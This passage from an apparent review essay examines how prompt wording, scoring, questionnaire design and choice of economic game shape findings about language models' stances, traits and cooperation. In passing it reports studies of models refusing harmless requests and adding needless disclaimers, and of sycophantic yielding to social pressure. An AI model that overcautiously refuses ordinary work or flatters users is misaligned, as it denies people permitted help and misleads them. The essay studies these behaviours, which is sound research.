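in which $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here $\theta$ is the model's stance on a dilemma, $m$ is the shift that the form of the question causes, and $s$ is small for a model whose answers switch abruptly from one side to the other. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2, a model with no leaning ($\theta = 0$) endorses the course 73 per cent of the time under one form and 27 per cent under the other. With a firm leaning ($\theta = 0.8$) the figures are 99 and 95 per cent. The same susceptibility produces a bias of 0.46 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still barely moved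 with word or position, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average bias proves little.

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest word and position effects. For example, it moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the position effect nearly vanished, but the bias towards "no" remained.

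Huang found at least one bias distinguishable from zero in every configuration. After a correction for the number of comparisons, and with biases of 0.05 or less excluded, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one. With 1.35 million trials, the estimates of how the models answer these dilemmas are precise, but conclusions about other dilemmas rest on a sample of 18 dilemmas.

### Is the scoring to blame?

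Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and scored most of the benchmarks in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability and ignored its written reply, so a model that would have phrased the right answer differently could lose the point. In the second method, another model was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the two answers meant the same.

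On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge did the scoring. With the judge, the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions, the rankings were about as stable without one. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the argument with a different method, which scores several phrasings of each answer option instead of only the printed one. This narrowed the measured gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

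However, Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every one. For the other 27 per cent, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48 per cent. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because the model always produced its most likely token. The average scores were steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The scoring argument therefore works well for benchmark totals but much less well for single answers, which a study of one dilemma or one game depends on.

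The judge also needs a correct answer to compare with, and a moral dilemma has none. Huang tried two other alternatives to the yes-or-no format. In the first, models rated how acceptable each course of action was on a numerical scale, using 24 forms that varied the range, direction and wording. The resulting stance varied between forms by only 0.10 to 0.21, while the yes-or-no biases reached 0.9 when measured on the same scale. In the second, models stated their decision in their own words, and two judge models from different companies classified 23,035 of these replies. Where both gave a classification, they agreed 99.3 per cent of the time, and all their disagreements were about whether the model had made a decision, not which decision it had made.

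Across the dilemmas, the free-text stance correlated with the graded ratings at 0.87 in the median configuration, and equally well with $z$ from the crossed yes-or-no questions. This is good evidence that the models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a single yes-or-no question distorts. Wording mattered little in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), where models were asked which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain, and could explain their choice. Paraphrasing 262 of these questions produced no statistically reliable shift in any of four models' choices, although other rewordings might.

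Behaviour that is an artefact in a test can still be normal in deployment. Companies use models as safety filters and graders that answer only yes or no, so a bias towards "no" affects real decisions. The free-text result would be misleading as evidence about such a filter.

### Trying prompts until one works

If wording can change a result this much, a researcher who tries enough wordings can get almost any result, perhaps without meaning to. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and truth, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results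 ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, each from a defensible design. Vaccaro offers the range only as an illustration, and it overstates the effect of wording alone because some of it reflects real differences between models and questions.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) likens tuning prompts to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their data and tests until a result becomes statistically significant. In both cases, each extra attempt raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect and each prompt has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show one, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent prompts does so is $1 - 0.95^k$, or 54 per cent for 15 prompts. Prompts on the same subject are not independent, so the true figure will usually be lower, but readers who see only the last prompt cannot calculate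 it. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) suggests that such choices may partly explain why studies disagree about how well models simulate people.

Machine-learning researchers usually guard against overfitting by tuning on one part of the data and testing on the held-out rest. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, explain why this can fail for prompts. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Suppose people with $20 to divide offer between $6 and $9. A prompt telling the model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match these data, including any half that is held out, but that prompt makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. A prompt such as "You are self-interested but fair" could carry over, but only a test on a different game can show whether it does.

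Manning and Horton therefore validate prompts on games that differ from those used for tuning. In their most extensive test, they created 883,320 new games months after fixing the prompts, so they could not have tuned the prompts to those games. In a random sample of 1,500, the model with the prompts gave people's choices 3.41 times as much probability, in the average game, as the same model without them.

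Preregistration also limits the search, because researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro proposes a template that also records the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, how refusals are treated and the number of prompts tried in pilot work. Anyone planning to test several wordings must list them all in advance and report them all afterwards. Lin would add a plan for controlling errors across the many comparisons, and would let researchers register in stages because prompts need some development.

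Manning and Horton themselves had doubted in 2023, in a paper with Filippas, that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". On their argument, it helps in ordinary research because experiments there are too expensive to repeat until one succeeds. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition is exactly why AI experiments need it. (Manning and Horton did preregister their later experiments, but these involved thousands of paid human subjects.)

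Both positions have the same problem, which is the main point of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). Because a released model is always available, a researcher can run the whole study first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's disclosure of pilot work relies on honesty. The paper instead proposes registering a study before the next model comes out and then running it on that model. Researchers then can't run the study before registering it, but if the effect fails to appear, the original finding may have been a fluke or the new model may behave differently.

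### Remedies and their cost

The remedy that takes the least work is counterbalancing, or using each order and each direction of a question equally often. For a yes-or-no question, this takes four prompts instead of one, and averaging the answers gives an estimate of the model's stance in which the effects of word and position largely cancel. Testing whether a model also tends to affirm requires the eight versions with letters. Free-text answers avoid the response format, but a second model has to classify them, and its classifications need some checking.

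Using many prompts can be inexpensive for short tasks. Hua and colleagues report that on ARC-Challenge their 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more than 100. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 prompt layouts for GPT-3.5 at an average cost of under $10 per task, using an algorithm that concentrates on the layouts most likely to be the best or the worst. But running twelve prompts still costs about twelve times as much as running one, which is a serious obstacle when a single trial takes an agent hours. Paraphrases also need checking, because rewording a question can change what is being measured. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* dropped every paraphrase that either of two judges rejected.

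Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores across prompts instead of a single score. Studies also need to report the number of prompts, because adding prompts can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it. The spreads that Sclar and colleagues found with ten layouts are therefore lower limits on the spread across all possible layouts. A standard deviation depends less on the number of prompts.

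Neither figure is informative about prompts unlike those in the sample. Twelve templates written by a language model may resemble one another more than they resemble what people type, and Lunardi and colleagues plan to try paraphrases written by users. Brunswik's representative design likewise calls for sampling from the prompts people actually use. For the invented study of bargaining, that would mean collecting the instructions companies give their purchasing agents and drawing the wordings from those.

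## Do personality and value questionnaires reveal stable traits in models?

A personality questionnaire averages the answers to dozens or even hundreds of statements, so its result depends less on one choice of words than the answer to a single question does. Psychologists use the average to estimate a trait, a lasting tendency that shows in many situations. The most familiar traits are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents read a statement such as "I worry about things" and mark how far they agree, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers have given models such questionnaires on personality, values, morality, politics and mental health, and many have reported the scores as psychological profiles.

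These profiles can be very stable. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), two personality questionnaires gave much the same results across repeated runs and temperature settings, though scales for depression and anxiety varied more. On one of the two, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. Alpha is the usual index of how well the items on a scale hang together. For $k$ items whose answers have an average correlation of $\bar r$,

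$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

and psychologists generally want at least 0.7. But the formula contains nothing except correlations between answers, so alpha is high whenever the answers rise and fall together, whatever the reason.

### Trait or response bias?

One possible reason is response bias, here a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement. Questionnaire designers detect it by including reverse-keyed items. Agreeing with "I worry about things" (forward-keyed) raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" (reverse-keyed) lowers it. A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone who just favours high numbers agrees with both.

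Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this into a measurement model. Let $\theta$ be a respondent's trait level, $b$ the response bias and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Apart from noise, the average answers to the forward-keyed items ($F$) and the reverse-keyed items ($R$) are

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

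The bias raises both averages, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$\text{trait} = m + \tfrac12(F - R), \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac12(F + R) - m$$

Huang's decomposition of yes-or-no answers uses sums and differences in a similar way.

Suppose a model rates neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5. It averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items, such as those saying that it worries, and 4.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, such as those saying that it keeps its cool. Its trait level is 3 + ½(4.2 − 4.0) = 3.1, almost neutral. Its bias toward agreeing is ½(4.2 + 4.0) − 3 = 1.1, more than half the distance from the midpoint to the end of the scale.

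A researcher could give this model almost any level of neuroticism by choosing the items. The usual scoring flips the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that 4.0 becomes 2.0, and then averages everything. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

$$\theta + (1-2p)\,b$$

The model scores 4.2 and looks anxious if all the items are forward-keyed, scores 2.0 and looks calm if all are reverse-keyed, and scores 3.1 with an equal mixture. Researchers can shift the score this way without intending to mislead, because many established questionnaires have few or no reverse-keyed items, and choosing a different questionnaire changes $p$.

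### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, 46 with openly available weights and 10 proprietary. They counted each model as one respondent and presented each item in a new conversation. They compared the models' answers with existing answers to the same inventory from 20,993 people.

People who scored higher on the forward-keyed neuroticism items gave lower answers to the reverse-keyed ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Across the models the correlation was +0.68. If $\rho$ is this correlation, and $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of trait and bias across respondents, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

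$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

which is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Over all five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number in answer to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

The study also used 24 instruments on risk-taking, some of them questionnaires and some choices between gambles, with human data from 1,507 people. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers were less consistent when a larger share of the items was reverse-keyed, and this correlation was much stronger than in people (−0.95 against −0.41). Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments where nearly every item was keyed in the same direction, but fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. Choices between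 gambles have the same problem, because a model that tends to pick option B looks bold when B is the riskier gamble and cautious when A is.

Each model's bias towards high or low answers was fairly steady within a given questionnaire, which explains how a profile can be repeatable without reflecting a trait. Some models favoured high answers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree with the user does not explain the pattern.

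The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is bias's share of the variation between models. That share could be high even if bias were small, provided all 56 models had the same strong personality, because trait levels would then hardly vary. The estimates for individual models count against this, since they cluster near the midpoint of every trait. However, most of the models in the panel are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for a separate estimate of the share, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for the strongest current models.

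The models may also have misread the reverse-keyed items. If a model with a real trait level of 4.2 treats every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed, both averages come out at 4.2, and the formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of 1.2. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would then give the right score. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, favours this explanation for several models, whose excess agreement came mostly from the reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues tested the most obvious cause of misreading, words such as "not", by dropping every reverse-keyed item that contained a negation. No correlation moved by more than 0.08, though the models may still have misread items in subtler ways.

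### Do the scores predict conduct?

A model's profile could still be useful, even if its origin is uncertain, if it predicted what the model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then set them related everyday tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The researchers counted gender-stereotyped words in the letters, compared how well-off the recommended neighbourhoods were, and had GPT-4o judge which moral values the advice favoured.

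Correlations between test scores and behaviour ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less sexist or racist tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled reference letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous".

Model size may explain part of the result for racism. Within a family, larger models tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but to favour white users more in the housing task. The Qwen 2.5 models' scores on the study's index of this favouritism rose steadily from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. A small model that knows little about Chicago can't easily steer white users to the city's richer districts, whatever its "attitudes". The study also used only one task for each test, and results from another task might have matched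 the test scores better.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) linked the behaviour it tested more closely to the questionnaire. Its framework, STAR, starts from questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers reworded 155 of these as advice a model might give, then used a model to write 16 scenarios for each, in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes and the user has not yet checked their savings. Human reviewers approved 2,262 scenarios, and ten people judged which action was better in each. The researchers then had 25 models rate their agreement with the statements and advise the users in at most two sentences, with one clear recommendation.

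In a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, all 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness. Yet in scenarios that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the second depends on how attractive the scenarios make the impulsive choice. The ranking of the models is better evidence of a mismatch, because models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. The researchers present this comparison in charts, without correlation coefficients. Requiring one clear recommendation also makes the test less like ordinary use, since models otherwise tended to hedge.

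Both studies began with traits that psychologists devised for people, which may fit models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales with alphas of at least 0.93. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

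The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Unreliable ratings cannot explain a figure this low, because guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), which people rated most reliably of the five qualities, had a correlation of −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although the models' self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

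Contreras also had three models rate the replies. For responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), but a researcher who relied on model judges alone would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

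People's questionnaire answers don't always match their behaviour either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and achievement, followed by dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they professed and the values they acted on was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between them means little. The ten models also made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between any two, so there were hardly any differences in their conduct for a questionnaire to predict. The correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

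In people, broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, whereas stated intentions about that behaviour reach about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared Big Five items with items about the specific task, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a card game. They tested 11 models on four tasks. For each model, they varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two opposite policies the items described, such as cautious or bold play, and correlated answers with behaviour across about 54 conditions. These correlations show whether a model's behaviour changes with its answers, whereas Jung, Taubenfeld and Contreras had mainly asked whether answers distinguish one model from another.

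| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty: stating and revising confidence in an answer | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy: giving way to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking: a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias: a word-association test | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. On the fourth task, a model that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias then made more stereotyped associations, a reversal that psychologists also find in people who try to suppress bias.

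The correlation between self-reported sycophancy and sycophantic behaviour disappeared when the task was moved to a new conversation. The models' self-reports were similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). When the questionnaire was still in view, the models had been acting on what they had just read and written. Users rarely give a deployed product a questionnaire first, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for predicting everyday behaviour. With all four tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in that column. Honesty is the most promising case, though Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional because they could not run one of their checks on it.

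### Does a match with human answers show a trait?

Some researchers also validate questionnaires by checking whether a model's answers relate to one another as people's answers do. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a favourable result in *AI Psychometrics*. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory from information systems research that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. They used 13 items to ask how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are, and whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 each completed the survey 500 times, and 248 people completed it once.

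The researchers then estimated path coefficients, which measure how strongly usefulness and ease of use each predict the intention to buy when the other is held constant. Both coefficients were positive and statistically significant in all four models, as they were in people, and Li and colleagues count this as external validity. This is a weak standard because it ignores the sizes of the coefficients, which differed considerably. In people, the coefficient was 0.65 for ease of use and 0.22 for usefulness. In GPT-4o, usefulness had the larger coefficient (0.46, against 0.30 for ease of use), as it did in the other three models. A shop that relied on the models would focus on making its recommendations more useful, even though its customers' answers suggest that ease of use matters more.

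The design also favoured positive coefficients. All 13 items are forward-keyed, so a response bias moves every answer in the same direction. Because the models' answers hardly varied from run to run, the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue from there. A model that stayed in the same part of the scale would produce positive correlations throughout. These effects can't fully explain the results, because in all four models, items about the same idea correlated more strongly than items about different ideas. The models therefore did distinguish usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy.

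That supports the claim that the models have learned which opinions tend to go together. Li and colleagues describe their subject in similar terms, as "psychological reasoning", the ability to understand and predict what people think. It does not follow that GPT-4o finds Amazon's recommendations useful or plans to shop there.

In Jung and colleagues' study, three correlations between models' questionnaire scores matched theory and earlier findings in people, but the same scores did not predict the models' conduct. Across the models, sexism scores correlated with racism scores at 0.47, and respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43. Concern for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37. Models train on text in which people express these attitudes together, so they can reproduce the pattern whether or not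 the attitudes guide their behaviour.

A model's answers can also match people's because researchers fitted it to human data. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes a language model fitted to human respondents' trait scores and checked against the structure of human answers. Agreement is evidence that the fitting worked, which is useful for simulating surveys but not for finding out what the model itself is like.

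*STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling values in models, draws a related distinction between recognising a value and preferring it. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time. A model that recognises values this well could answer a questionnaire the way a person with almost any set of values would.

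A poor match with human answers doesn't prove that a model has no traits. Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion and point out that an item like "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a system without a body. Models may have stable dispositions that questionnaires for people miss.

A more direct test, based on the causal account of validity that Lin cites, is to change the supposed trait and see whether both the score and the conduct change with it. Kocielnik and colleagues came close to this by giving 11 models 30 different personas. The personas often made self-reports more varied and usually made them more consistent from one conversation to the next. But in separate conversations, none of the nine models whose answers had failed to predict their behaviour became predictable, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

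## Does the choice of game decide the finding?

In economic games, researchers watch models make choices that affect their own scores and other players', so the results don't depend on what models report about themselves, as questionnaire results do. Most studies use canonical games, the standard games of economics, which have fixed rules and payoffs and each allow only a few kinds of choice. A model can look cooperative in one and selfish in another, so a claim about its character may depend on which game the researchers picked.

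The prisoner's dilemma keeps its structure under many sets of payoffs. Instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a lone defector can get 10, two cooperators 6 each, two defectors 2 each and a lone cooperator nothing. Other canonical games pose different problems:

- In a coordination game, players gain by choosing the same option, and in the version called the battle of the sexes each player prefers a different one.
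- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.
- The dictator game is the same except that the second player cannot reject.
- In the trust game, one player sends some points to another, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many to return.
- In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them all.

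If $N$ players contribute amounts $c_j$ and the experimenter multiplies the pot by $r$, player $i$ gains

$$\pi_i = \frac{r}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j - c_i$$

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used a three-player version of the public goods game, in which each player either contributes 10 points or keeps them. When the multiplier $r$ is 2, a contribution returns 6.67 points to every player, so the contributor loses 3.33 points although the group as a whole gains 10.

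### A habit that wins one game and loses another

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran 1,224 games of ten rounds between language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each game gave two players two options each, and the games came from six families. A model's score was the points it won as a share of the most it could have won. All five models scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma family than in the family that includes the battle of the sexes. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the first and 0.80 in the second.

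That gap is modest, but a closer look at one game from each family showed a sharper contrast. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 met a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Defecting earned more points than cooperating would have, and the score counts only a player's own points, so GPT-4 looked like a strong player. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 met a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in only half of the rounds. A match was worth 10 points to GPT-4 on its favourite and 7 on the other option, so it earned 50 points over ten rounds, when following the partner would have earned 85.

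GPT-4 kept choosing the option that suited it best and did not adjust to its partner, which could explain both results. A researcher would have reported a capable strategist after running only the first game, or a model that cannot coordinate after running only the second.

Even "cannot coordinate" may be too broad. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of games set in AI safety scenarios, includes a coordination game in which players must choose the same option without communicating. The models succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. These models are newer than GPT-4, but the task also differs because it does not require taking turns.

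### Twenty-five models and thirty-eight games

Affonso (2026) tested such contrasts on a much larger scale in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The study covers 51,906 trials, with 25 models from seven companies and 38 games in eight categories, including cooperation, coordination, trust and negotiation. Each trial was a complete game, usually of ten rounds. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played one another, copies of themselves, and programs with fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The other nine models, from the companies' stronger lines, played only against the programs.

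The models' coordination rates, the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched, ranged from 62 to 85 per cent. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models would have looked similar in a study that used only coordination games, and very different in one that used only cooperation games.

The coordination figures include matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Two skilled players would match half the time, so a higher match rate in that game is not better coordination.

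Affonso also had models bargain by claiming shares of a sum. Average claims ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, and Affonso concludes that they did not depend on how cooperative a model was. That counts against the invented study's forecast of fair bargaining, which was based on 70 per cent cooperation. However, the evidence is thinner than the size of the dataset suggests. The claims come from matches between models, which involved only the sixteen mostly small ones, and Affonso gives ranges instead of a correlation. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative, claimed 32 to 41 per cent in one bargaining game, while OpenAI's newest models claimed more, so there may be a weak link between cooperation and claims. Still, claims varied so little that a buyer could not have learned much about them from a cooperation rate.

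Details within a game matter too. The prompts included the number of rounds, so the models could identify the last round, after which nobody could punish a defection.

| Model | Cooperation overall (%) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
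| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The two Claude models have almost the same overall cooperation rate but differ in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. These models might therefore rank quite differently in a one-round game, where the only round is also the last, than in a ten-round game.

Cooperation also shifted between generations of models, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for a later Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent to 28.5 and then 56.8. Larger models do not fit either trend neatly. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 per cent, well below Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's eight models had nearly identical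 coordination rates, so a researcher who tracked them with coordination games alone would have missed the change in cooperation.

Some of the differences between models reflect how their opponents played. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. In rounds after the first, Opus's opponents had just cooperated 72 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for opponents of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and responded as it usually did, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of those rounds instead of 37. The opponents were partly responding to the models' own moves, so the difference in how much cooperation the models met is not purely chance. The nine stronger models played each program only once per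 game. The overall cooperation rate for Opus 4.6 comes from 72 trials, with a 95 per cent interval from 64 to 79 per cent. Affonso planned to vary the story around the games but did not do so at scale.

### Multiplying every payoff

Some changes to a game should make no difference. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is multiplied by ten, so that 10, 6, 2 and 0 become 100, 60, 20 and 0, the best reply to each move and the ranking of the outcomes stay the same, so in standard theory the two games are equivalent.

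Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five models each played against a copy of themselves at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. Across five languages and several combinations of instructions, they played 10,000 games and made 200,000 decisions. The payoffs were penalties, as in the classic story of two suspects under interrogation, and players were told to keep their totals low. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10.

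| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |

Every model's cooperation varied with the scale by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the numbers grew. Because the models often moved in opposite directions, the average cooperation of all five varied by only 0.154, and three of them individually varied by more than that.

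Most of the change occurred at the small end of the scale, where the penalties were fractions. This may be why *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which studied how models treat players similar to themselves, found that multiplying the payoffs by 3 or by 10 made no qualitative difference. The choice of units probably affects studies that use ordinary whole numbers less than the table suggests.

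Han and colleagues point out that theory predicts no effect of scale only for players who care about nothing but the penalties. Their prompts also contained the interrogation story and a line telling each player that it was cooperative or selfish, neither of which scaled with the penalties. Oddly, at the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

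A simple misreading would produce this pattern. If players took the penalties for rewards, each would expect to score higher by choosing the cooperative option, whatever the other did, although both would expect to score higher if neither chose it. A selfish player would then choose the "cooperative" option, and the choice would be scored as cooperation. Huynh and colleagues suspected something like this in an earlier study with the same numbers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to be maximising its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at a tenth of the usual scale. They themselves describe the numbers as rewards, although their scoring is right only for penalties. If misreading is the cause, the scale partly changed whether the models understood the game, and the recorded rates are a poor measure of cooperation.

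### Language, story and stakes

Within each model, the effect of scale differed between languages by a factor of about two, although the language of the prompt should not matter either. The most cooperative language also varied from model to model. Han and colleagues do not attribute these differences to language alone, because their Arabic and Chinese prompts describe penalties and then include an instruction to maximise the player's reward. Huynh and colleagues compared English with Vietnamese in the public goods game. When instructed to cooperate, GPT-4o contributed far more often in English, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both languages. The researchers repeated each condition at most ten times, so the comparison is only suggestive.

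Changing the story can have larger effects. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model write prisoner's dilemmas as short stories, 100 for each combination of topic, relationship between the players, and real or imaginary setting. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 per cent of the time and with enemies 44 per cent. On average, it cooperated 59 per cent of the time in both real and imaginary settings, but the setting made a big difference in some combinations, such as stories about allies in fifth-century politics, where cooperation fell from 98 per cent in the real world to 37 per cent in an imaginary one.

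The stories do not state the payoffs, so some may not preserve the game. In one, the head of the International Monetary Fund must choose between offering loans with strict conditions or more flexible terms, while the World Bank decides which approach to support. The consequences described for each combination follow roughly the order that a prisoner's dilemma requires. But a model may choose strict conditions because it learned in training that they are sound policy, and the scoring would treat that as a choice about cooperation.

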